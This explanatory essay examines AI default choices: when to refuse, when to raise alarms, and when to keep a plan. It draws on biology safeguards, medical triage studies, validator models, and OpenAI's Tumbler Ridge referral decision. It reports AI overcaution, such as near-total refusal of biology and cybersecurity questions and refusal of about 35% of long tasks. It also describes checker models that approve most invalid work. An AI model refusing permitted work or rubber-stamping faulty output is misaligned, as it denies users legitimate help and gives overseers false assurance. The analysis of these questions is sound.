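Models favour answers that appear in their own turns, so an earlier refusal might make another more likely, and an earlier answer might make the model more willing to continue. There is little evidence for either effect. Anthropic's policy experts read long test conversations with Mythos 5.1 and noticed that it "sometimes relaxed a line it had already drawn", which is, if anything, the opposite of sticking to a refusal. They also found that it sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted. Neither pattern was pervasive, and both could be explained by pressure from the simulated user, who was trying to steer the model towards harm.

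Success rates for whole conversations don't settle the question either. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.9% of single harmful requests about child safety, but behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 84% of longer conversations on the subject. The longer tests use different scenarios and give the model more chances to fail. If the model erred independently in 2% of turns, a similar share of nine-turn conversations would be free of errors.

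A better experiment would end every conversation with the same request and change only whether the model had refused or answered an earlier one. It would also need to allow for cases where earlier messages should affect the answer, because they can reveal what a person intends. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is typically clear only from the conversation as a whole. A model that judged each message separately would do badly on these tests.

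### Is refusing the safe option?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe. The reason it gives is that failing to provide information or support has real downsides, even if they are sometimes worth accepting. In the paracetamol example, a refusal leaves the person with a headache to guess and gives the person at risk no help, even though refusing can seem safe because the assistant hasn't contributed to any harm.

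Yet Anthropic chose something close to refusal by default for biology. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions. *Classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, sent those questions to a less capable model instead. The very low over-refusal rates in the table don't include these blocks, because Anthropic ran those tests without the classifiers.

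The safeguards heavily affected a small group of users, so an average over all users is of little use to a biologist. Anthropic said at the launch that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to the weaker model partway through.

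Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes a strong case for this caution. The company's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give somebody developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. Such people know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so a model that refuses only when it recognises harm may miss the most dangerous requests. A single miss could be catastrophic, and nobody can take the information back. The broad block also let Anthropic release the model for other uses weeks or months sooner than if it had waited for more precise safeguards.

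Sending people to a weaker model also makes each false alarm less harmful, which justifies a lower threshold. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the threshold is 10%. It falls to about 2% if the weaker model's answer removes four fifths of the loss from a false alarm. Access to the weaker model helps a student with a routine question much more than a researcher who needs the stronger one.

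The argument for caution is weakest when a more precise classifier is available. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%, and the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Most of the questions originally blocked were therefore ones Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer once it could identify them, such as requests to interpret lab results.

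Professional research remained blocked, and refusing it can itself do harm. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A drug developer and an attacker can ask questions about such work that look the same, so reading the request better may not be enough to tell them apart.

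In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic asks for evidence about the user. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in both fields, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. The default on these subjects is to decline until the user has shown that the work is legitimate. Verification moves part of the burden of proof from each question to a single application, but a researcher who is wrongly turned away will keep getting the same refusals.

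## When do AI systems raise an alarm?

When an AI system refuses a request, the person who made it sees the refusal and can rephrase the request or complain. An alarm goes to somebody else, such as a doctor, a moderator or the police. Because the system stays silent by default, usually nobody hears about the cases it misses. Cases that need an alarm are also rare, so even a good detector can raise more false alarms than real ones.

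### Ten serious cases in ten thousand

Suppose a system reads 10,000 messages, ten of them from people in serious danger. It flags 90% of the serious messages and wrongly flags 2% of the others. That produces 9 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so roughly one alert in 23 is correct. If half the messages were serious, 98% of the same system's alerts would be correct.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a system that never raises an alarm would handle 99.9% of the messages correctly, compared with 98% for this detector.

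The people who read the alerts will want fewer of them, and the easiest way to reduce them is to raise the threshold. The table shows the effect of raising it, assuming the detector's scores for serious and harmless messages follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| Harmless messages flagged | Needless alerts | Serious cases caught, of 10 | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
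| 2% | 200 | 9.0 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 7.8 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6.0 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 3.5 | 78% |

Cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 0.5% removes about 120 needless alerts for each extra miss. The next cut removes only 22 per extra miss, and the last removes fewer than 4. Yet the alerts look better after each cut, and one-sided records can hide the extra misses.

Whether the first cut is a good idea depends on what an alert does. If a reviewer reads each alert in two minutes, 120 alerts take four hours, which is time well spent to find a person in serious danger. If each alert sends police to somebody's door, the cut looks much more reasonable.

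### Does rarity itself cause misses?

The table assumes that a detector is equally good at spotting serious cases however rare they are, but people tend to miss more of what they're looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005). Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, they also gave up sooner on images where they hadn't found one.

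Some of that caution makes sense. Suppose a shape is 20 times as likely to appear in an image with a tool as in one without. If half of all images contain a tool, an image with the shape has a 95% chance of containing one. If only one image in a thousand contains a tool, that chance is 2%. Someone who considers a missed tool and a false alarm equally bad should then say "no tool", but airport security doesn't weigh them equally.

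When a language model judges each case in a fresh conversation, a long run of harmless cases can't affect its next judgment, because it has no record of them. It could still have learned from its training that alarms are usually wrong. If it works through many cases in one conversation, its earlier "nothing wrong" answers stay in its context and might make the next one more likely. A proper test would mix the same serious cases with different numbers of harmless ones, and present each mix both in one conversation and in separate ones.

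*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tests current models on rare faults, though it doesn't vary how rare they are. The models checked BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that are each meant to contain one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Human judges found 5.5% of the pairs faulty. A panel of three models, each choosing the better sentence, flagged only 1.7% of the pairs and caught 11% of the faulty ones. It still agreed with the human verdict on about 95% of pairs, roughly what a panel that never flagged anything would score.

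When the models rated each sentence separately on a five-point scale, they caught far more of the faulty pairs, between 38% and 52%, but at most 19% of their flags were correct. So a good part of the panel's failure to flag faulty pairs came from how the researchers asked the question, and changing the question mostly replaced misses with false alarms.

### Validators that accept too much

Developers often use one language model to check another's work, and the work is accepted if the checker finds nothing wrong. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as checkers. The models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had labelled part of this feedback as valid or invalid.

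Most of the validators recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this an agreeableness bias and point out that high overall accuracy hides it because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

A validator that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback is right 90.7% of the time. One that approves everything without reading it is right 92.5% of the time, because 92.5% of the feedback is valid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its accuracy is about 81.5%, and a developer who chose a validator by accuracy would reject it.

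Gemini wasn't necessarily better at telling good feedback from bad. Its d′, which measures that ability independently of the threshold for objecting, is about 1.1. A validator at 96% and 25% has the same d′ but differs in how readily it objects.

"Agreeableness" may also be the wrong name for the problem. With a d′ of 1.1 and so few bad items, a validator maximises its accuracy by catching only about 4% of them. A model that had learned to be right as often as possible on mostly good work would be even more lenient than these were. If that is what happened, the problem is that misses and false alarms are treated as equally bad, and that the validators can't tell good items from bad ones well enough. The acceptance rates alone don't show whether the models also favour the word "valid".

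A majority vote of the 14 validators caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because most of the models tended to accept the same kinds of mistake. When any four votes were enough to reject an item, the group caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The study covers a single task and all of its models are from 2025 or earlier, but the BLiMP result suggests that newer models can have the same problem.

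### An emergency that doesn't look like one

Researchers have measured both errors most carefully in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives consumers health guidance. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it with 960 prompts for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

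The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added findings such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether the prompt included a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. For every prompt, the service had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct answers, accepting only one level in half the cases and two neighbouring levels in the other half.

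Among the cases with one correct answer, the service underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), telling those patients to see a doctor within a day or two. It overestimated the urgency in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent complaints (65%), mostly by sending people to a routine appointment they didn't need. It did much better on cases of intermediate urgency, getting 93% right for patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% right for those who should do so within two days.

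The study's alarming 52% miss rate rests on only two medical emergencies. They were a severe asthma attack, which produced 28 of the 33 misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a supplementary test of strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas, the service sent all 128 cases to the emergency department. Pooling the two sets lowers the miss rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the service misses emergencies among real users, because the scenarios were not chosen to match what real users ask.

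The asthma case is still worrying because the service's explanation identified the raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, then gave reasons not to act on it, such as that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Adding test results reduced over-triage of minor complaints from 95% to 34%. The share of emergencies it missed rose from 47% to 56%, though chance could explain that increase. Partly reassuring test results may make a model more likely to recommend waiting.

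The service also exaggerated minor complaints, so it doesn't have a simple bias towards silence. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it favours the middle of the scale. Some of that pattern is unavoidable, because errors at either end of the scale can only move towards the middle. The borderline cases show stronger signs of a lean towards waiting. When the physicians would accept either the emergency department or a visit within two days, the service chose the later visit 73% of the time. Those answers were acceptable, though, and only 3 of 480 borderline responses fell below what the physicians considered safe.

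Misleading remarks increased how often borderline recommendations shifted, from 3% to 13%. The shifts went towards less urgent care in only 21 of 40 cases, so they are better evidence that the service was easily swayed than that it preferred to wait.

All of those recommendations came from a choice between four named levels, which is nearly a one-stage choice. The same service also had a true gate, a banner with a crisis line number that appeared only if something triggered it. The researchers tested 14 prompts about suicidal thoughts, in 16 variants each. Ten of the prompts never triggered the banner. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without test results and in none of the 16 that mentioned normal blood tests, which have no bearing on the risk. It was also less reliable for people who had a method in mind than for someone who didn't.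 Changing the threshold wouldn't fix these errors, because the gate ranks the cases wrongly.

Other studies found fewer missed emergencies. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* made a small comparison of ChatGPT and Gemini with Britain's NHS 111 online symptom checker. Both chatbots recognised all five emergencies, while the symptom checker missed one, but both chatbots overrated the urgency of a kidney infection. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The tools and the definitions of under-triage differ, so these ranges don't contradict the ChatGPT Health result, but they make it unwise to treat 52% as typical. ChatGPT Health also ran on a small version of GPT-5 during the test, and OpenAI has released much stronger models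 since.

### Asking before guessing

An agent can also raise a much milder alarm by asking its user a question. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from descriptions of software bugs and let coding agents ask a simulated user for the missing information. The agents did much better on the incomplete descriptions when they asked. But they had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones and tended not to ask unless the prompt encouraged it.

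An agent should ask the user when it expects a guess to cause more rework, on average, than the time a question would take. Suppose a wrong guess leads to an hour of rework and a question takes five minutes of the user's time. An agent that is 85% sure faces an expected nine minutes of rework, so it should ask. At 95%, the expected rework is three minutes, so it should guess.

This rule goes wrong if the agent applies it to each doubt separately. Five separate guesses, each 95% likely to be right, add up to an expected 15 minutes of rework. If the user could clear up all five in one five-minute exchange, the agent should ask, even though no single doubt justifies an interruption. The agent would need to keep a running total, as with a series of small flight delays.

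The rule also assumes that the agent's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. An agent that hasn't noticed a missing detail may be 99% sure of the wrong interpretation, in which case a confidence threshold won't make it ask.

### The account that OpenAI didn't report

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after considering whether to tell the police and deciding against it.

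OpenAI's automated system flagged the Canadian school shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company was looking for "furtherance of violent activities". The Decoder reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees discussed alerting Canadian police before management decided not to.

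OpenAI said the case had not met its threshold for raising an alarm. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The detector had flagged the material and people had read it, but the case stopped at the final step.

A rule like that can be much stricter than it sounds. Suppose it requires a user to reveal a target, a means and a time, and that someone who intends violence has a 60% chance of mentioning each. If the three are independent, only 22% of such people would reveal all of them. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible because a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account.

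That is an unusually clear example of a threshold deciding the outcome, since OpenAI says the same evidence would now lead to the opposite decision. But OpenAI said this two weeks after the shooting, when no company would have wanted to say anything else. According to the letter, the criteria had changed several months earlier, so the shooting didn't prompt the change, but we can't tell from the letter how reviewers would have applied the new criteria without knowing what happened next.

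Lowering the threshold for notifying the police doesn't change which cases the earlier steps filter out. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes four steps: an automated flag, a review by trained staff, a deeper investigation for a limited number of cases, and a decision to notify the police if there is an imminent and credible risk to others. If each step passed on 90% of the dangerous cases, the police would be notified of about 66% of them. The reason for having several steps is that each one also removes false alarms. In the letter, OpenAI also commits to reviewing the thresholds its automated systems use, which matters because staff can't review a case that those systems never flag.

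OpenAI banned the user's account, a response between staying silent and contacting the police. The ban ended her use of that account, but it also meant that OpenAI could learn nothing more from it. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. A ban can make a problem feel dealt with while leaving the danger to other people unchanged.

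British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Survivors and witnesses are suing too. A California judge has ordered the release of most of the chat logs on 8 December, over OpenAI's objections (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Knowing about the shooting makes almost any earlier warning sign look decisive, but the logs should help outsiders judge the 2025 decision by what the reviewers could have read at the time.

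### What 200 referrals can and can't tell us

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo points out that it didn't say how many led to arrests, how many it had made in earlier quarters, or how many conversations they came from.

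Without those figures, we can't tell whether OpenAI's referral threshold is now too strict, too loose or about right. Two hundred referrals could include 150 real threats and 50 mistakes, or the reverse. Even a full list of outcomes would leave out missed threats, unless somebody also audited a sample of the accounts that OpenAI flagged but didn't refer. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing error rates.

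In one Florida case, the alarm was right, and the police had independent evidence to confirm it. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. The woman then told local police that he had been harassing her for weeks. They arrested him in May 2026. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and a written death threat, and received eight years' probation, according to a USA Today story that IT之家 relayed in *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026).

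Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI handed over messages in which he appeared to discuss killing his son and attacking police officers. They released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI left out ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only the user's side of the conversation. A user's answer to a chatbot's question about a story can look very different without the question, so such a report may leave out some of the context that OpenAI's reviewers had.

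### When staying silent breaks the law

Where the law requires a report, reporting becomes the default. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse for such material in the first half of 2026, over 300 times the quarterly rate of its police referrals for violence. The legal duty can't explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of content may not be equally common, and recognising a known image is easier than judging whether somebody means what they write. But a reviewer who finds such an image doesn't have to decide whether reporting it is worthwhile.

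Newer laws similarly require developers to report failures of AI systems themselves. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report a user who described gun violence.

A company that can't decide whether to report an event stays silent for as long as the doubt lasts, unless a deadline eventually makes that silence a violation. Under a deadline, employees who want to stay silent have to argue that the event doesn't qualify, and they may have to defend that argument later if the event becomes public. This shifts the burden of proof to them, as happens to a biologist who must show that their work is legitimate before a model will help.

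Reporting still depends on whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, and if it doesn't, the old default applies. A company can also avoid that question by not looking very hard, because the California deadline runs from discovery. A duty to report therefore has little force without some duty to monitor, which may make OpenAI's August 2026 proposal more important than it seems. It would update SB 53 to require developers to monitor their most advanced models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.

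A shorter deadline also lowers the threshold for reporting. If it takes a week to investigate a strange event, a developer with 15 days can finish before deciding whether to report it. A developer with 72 hours has to report a suspicion or risk being late, so New York should receive more reports of incidents that turn out to be minor. Those reports are easier to accept than a needless referral to the police, since they only create some unnecessary work for officials and may embarrass a company.

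### The case against a lower threshold

After the Tumbler Ridge disaster, OpenAI defended itself by saying that it had to weigh safety against privacy and avoid the unintended harm of referring people too broadly, The Verge reported. This is a serious argument against having companies report anything that looks dangerous, and it is stronger because attacks are rare.

Suppose one in 500 users who describe gun violence at length would go on to attack somebody, and a police visit would prevent half of those attacks. Reporting all 500 would then prevent half an attack on average and send police to 499 people who would have hurt nobody. That is worthwhile only if an attack is at least about 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit. Many people would say a school shooting is. If the true rate were one in 50,000, an attack would have to be about 100,000 times as bad, and far fewer people would say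 it is. Both rates are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published real ones.

In this calculation, the benefit of an alarm also depends on what the police can do with it. If they can do nothing with a vague report from another country, the report is an intrusion with no benefit. OpenAI's promise to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police therefore strengthens the case for reporting, even if the company gets no better at detecting threats.

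Some of the people who write about violence are novelists or frightened teenagers, and a needless visit from armed police can go badly. When OpenAI announced its referral policy, Futurism raised the concern that someone could impersonate another person and type threats to send the police to that person's home. A lower threshold for referral makes this easier. People struggling with violent thoughts may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect to be reported to the police. The company would then have less to detect, and those people would have one less place to be talked out of violence.

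The last objection is that more alerts can lead to fewer discoveries. Suppose the reviewers in the example of 10,000 messages have time to read only 50 alerts. At the loosest threshold, they get 209 alerts, and if they pick 50 at random, they find about two of the ten serious cases. With the false-flag rate at 0.5%, the detector catches fewer serious cases, but the reviewers get only 58 alerts and find nearly seven. They could do equally well with the looser threshold if they read the alerts in order of score, so part of the problem is the order in which they read them.

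Patients also ignore alerts. In one study in the systematic review of triage tools, 53% of the people the tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit in the next 48 hours. Some may have been right that they were fine. But when a tool sends too many people to hospital, its users, including those with severe asthma, learn to judge for themselves whether they need to go.

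## When is keeping the current course the right default?

An agent can be right to keep its plan even when a better one exists, just as some of the patients who ignored an emergency alert were probably right to stay at home. Changing plans takes effort, waiting can bring useful information, other people may be relying on the current plan, and an established routine at least has a track record. These are good reasons to keep the current plan, but whether they apply depends on facts that a designer can check.

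### The cost of switching

Suppose a coding agent has built part of a program on one library and then finds a better one. Rewriting the finished part would take six hours, and the better library would save ten minutes on each remaining module. With 50 modules left, switching saves more than eight hours and is worth it. With 20 left, it saves just over three hours, so the agent should keep the current library. An agent therefore needs a better reason to change near the end of a task than near the start.

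The agent should count only the hours a rewrite would take, not the hours it has already spent on the old library, because it can't get those back either way.

Because switching takes effort, two agents in the same situation can also be right to make different choices. If moving between the libraries takes six hours in either direction and the better one would save only four, each agent should stay with the library it started with. Economists call this kind of persistence hysteresis. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of foreign companies that began selling in the United States when a strong dollar made it profitable and kept selling there after the dollar weakened.

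### Waiting before an irreversible change

Pindyck also shows that a firm can be right to postpone an investment even if it expects to make money. In his example, the firm can build a factory for $800 that will produce one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. The firm discounts future income at 10% a year.

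If the firm builds now, its expected income is worth $1,100, which leaves a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit in today's money is

0.5 × (1,500 − 800/1.1) = $386.

The $1,500 is today's value of receiving $150 a year from next year onwards. Waiting is better by $86, even though the firm gives up a year of sales, because the firm avoids spending $800 on a factory that may turn out to be worth only $550.

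Pindyck calculates that the firm should therefore build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642, so the expected income has to be at least 1.7 times the cost. The firm needs this margin only if it can't recover its money and can still invest later. If it had to choose between building now and never building, it should build now.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, had applied similar reasoning to wilderness that no one could restore once it was developed. The possibility that people might later learn how much the land is worth to them is an extra reason to leave it alone for now. Economists call this benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

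The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck measure the net value of waiting, whereas quasi-option value is the value of learning if one waits (Traeger 2014, *On option values in environmental and resource economics*). In the factory example, a firm that waited a year and then built regardless of the price would expect a profit of $273. Learning the price before deciding raises this to $386, so the information is worth about $114. The delay reduces expected profit by $27, so the net gain from waiting is $86. An agent that waits without learning anything gets only the loss, so it should know what it hopes to learn before it waits.

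The booking agent can face the same choice. Suppose flight B is 30 points better than flight A if the client's dinner goes ahead and 20 points worse if the host cancels it. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the host will decide tonight. Switching to B now gains 5 points on average. Waiting until tomorrow gains 13 on average, even after a higher fare takes 4 points off B's advantage, because the agent will switch only if the dinner is on.

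If the airline lets the client return to flight A for free until tomorrow, the agent should switch now. The average gain is 15 points, and the agent can switch back if the host cancels.

Staying can also be the irreversible choice. Even if the client can't return to A, switching now is better when there is a 70% chance that somebody will take the last seat on B overnight, because waiting then gains only 3.9 points. Pollution can work the same way. A factory that a regulator shuts down can start up again if the damage turns out to have hardly mattered, but nobody can bring back an ecosystem that collapses while the regulator waits. In such cases, the value of keeping options open favours changing course.

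### Plans that other people rely on

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future instead of deciding when the time comes. One reason is that careful thought takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. The other is that intentions help people coordinate. Once Bratman has decided to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday, he can arrange to see a friend beforehand, and his spouse can plan to meet him. Those arrangements would be of little use if he kept reconsidering the flight, so people normally stick to their intentions.

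Someone can reasonably carry out a plan that they would have dropped if they had stopped to think. For example, the repair robot Rosie was right to install a slightly worse tube because comparing it with the better one would have delayed important work.

People rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan, since that would take time too, so Bratman evaluates their habits of reconsidering. Suppose ten small surprises come up during a project. Each review of the plan takes away 3 points, and only one of the ten reviews would find an improvement, worth 20 points. Reviewing the plan every time loses 10 points overall, so ignoring small surprises is the better habit, even though it misses the improvement.

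A stable plan is also useful because other people know they can rely on it. A friend who knows that you rarely cancel lunch will go further out of their way to meet you. For AI agents, this reason will probably still apply when saving thinking time no longer matters. A faster model can reconsider a booking in less time, but the client's spouse still needs to know which flight to meet.

A habit of keeping plans can also keep a plan in place after the reasons for it are gone. Suppose the host cancels the dinner that made flight A attractive, and nobody is meeting the client at the airport. An agent that leaves settled bookings alone would still keep the flight. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart made a similar objection to moral rules. He argued that if we keep promises only because doing so usually has good results, it is "superstitious rule-worship" to keep one when breaking it would clearly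 be better.

Bratman replies that habits should settle only the cases where the answer isn't obvious. Someone who can plainly see that a change is worth the trouble should reconsider, unless they have a special reason to distrust their judgement. He also doubts that an intention can be a reason in itself, since people could then justify a bad choice by making it. But his reply helps only people who notice that their reasons no longer hold, and a habit of not reconsidering makes them less likely to notice.

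Bratman suggests that a different standard may suit machines, because a designer can choose whichever habits work best overall, even if they sometimes make the machine keep a plan when it can detect that changing would be better. A puzzle by Gregory Kavka shows how this could help. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you truly intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you ill but do no lasting harm. You get the money before the time comes to drink. If you know that you will reconsider in the afternoon, you can't form the intention, because by then you will have no reason to drink. A machine that never reconsidered could form the intention and collect the money.

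Booking agents could benefit from keeping their reservations. A hotel might hold rooms without a deposit for an agent that always does, but not for one that cancels whenever it finds a better price.

### Changing only where there is enough data

An existing routine may also deserve some trust because people have seen its results. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. The learner starts from an existing policy, the baseline, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learner also has a fixed record of past actions and their results, but it can't try anything new.

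The designer chooses a minimum number of examples, N. If the record has fewer than N examples of an action in some situation, the learner copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the best estimated results.

Suppose the baseline keeps the client's flight after 90% of schedule changes and rebooks after 10%, and N, the minimum number of examples the learner needs of an action, is 20. A record of 100 schedule changes will contain about 10 rebookings, which is too few. The learner therefore keeps rebooking at 10% and assigns the other 90% to keeping the flight, the only action with enough examples. The new policy is identical to the old one, however well the rebookings turned out. A record of 1,000 schedule changes will contain about 100 rebookings, so the learner can compare the two actions and always choose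 the one that has worked better.

With more than two actions, the learner can improve part of a policy and leave the rest alone. Laroche and colleagues give this example.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough examples? | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 20% | 20% |

Action 4 looks best, but the learner doesn't take it more often, because its few good results may have been luck. The learner also keeps taking action 1, which looks worst. A variant of the rule lets the learner drop actions like action 1. This variant has no formal guarantee, but it did better in most of the experiments.

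The original rule guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy performs no more than ζ below the baseline, where

ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × log(2SA × 2^S / δ)] − estimated improvement.

S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions and V is the largest total reward or loss possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, which ranges from 0 (future rewards don't count) to just under 1. The first part of the formula allows for errors in the record and shrinks as N grows. If the estimated improvement is larger than this allowance, ζ is negative and the new policy is very probably better than the baseline.

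The guarantee requires a lot of data. In an example with one situation, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, no future rewards and δ = 5%, the allowance for error is 2.85 when N is 20, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 2. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 takes an N of about 16,000. Much smaller values of N worked well in the researchers' simulations, so in practice a designer would have to choose N by testing.

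Laroche and colleagues simulated learners crossing a small grid where moves sometimes went in the wrong direction. They repeated the training 100,000 times and looked at the average result and the worst 1%. An ordinary learner usually improved on the baseline but sometimes learned disastrous policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on actions that appeared in the data only once or twice. The learners that fell back on the baseline almost never did worse than it, even in their worst runs.

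This caution was a disadvantage when the baseline was poor. In another set of tasks, where the baseline's performance was only a tenth of the way from random behaviour to the best possible, the ordinary learner had better average results and was also safer. The cautious learners stayed too close to the baseline when data were scarce, though they caught up on larger datasets.

They could catch up because this baseline behaved fairly randomly, which gave them examples of better actions. A booking agent that rebooks after 1% of schedule changes needs about 2,000 of them to produce 20 examples. An agent that never rebooks produces no examples, so the learner copies its zero probability of rebooking. After a million schedule changes it will still keep flight A, even if rebooking would have been better every time. The guarantee still holds, because the new policy is exactly as good as the old one.

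*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the strict minimum of data for departing from the current policy with a gradual limit. The learner can change more where its estimates are more certain. This method keeps a safety guarantee and significantly improves results. But if nobody has ever rebooked a client, somebody still has to try it to learn how it turns out, preferably with tickets that allow free changes.

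### Anthropic's preference for ordinary behaviour

In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to keep to conventional, expected behaviour. If Claude has doubts about a task, Anthropic prefers that it take a mild step, such as raising a concern or declining to proceed, rather than drastic action on its own initiative.

When Anthropic announced the constitution, it explained that it put human oversight above even the model's ethics because current models can cause harm through mistaken beliefs, flawed values or a limited understanding of context. The same reason also supports keeping to ordinary behaviour. A booking agent that finds a strange series of payments may be missing most of the facts. If it asks the client's accountant, it may get an innocent explanation within minutes, but if it calls the police, the consequences are hard to undo. Raising a concern therefore has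 the same advantage as waiting to build the factory, because the agent can learn more before it does anything irreversible.

Bratman's exception for people with a special reason to distrust their own judgement matters here too, because Anthropic believes its models currently have such a reason.

Anthropic doesn't ask Claude for simple obedience. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), a critique of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, points out that the constitution encourages some refusals. For example, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

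Keeping the current course can itself cause harm. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *AI character is a big deal*, describe a Soviet officer whose protocol required him to report a warning of an incoming American nuclear strike. He correctly judged that the warning was false and didn't pass it on. They also describe the Alpha Group commanders who refused to storm the Russian White House during the 1991 coup, which then collapsed.

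These cases are a strong objection to always doing what is expected, but not to taking mild steps, because the officer and the commanders only declined to proceed. Since the people who broke the rules in these cases were right, a fair test of the default would also include officers who wrongly dismissed real warnings.

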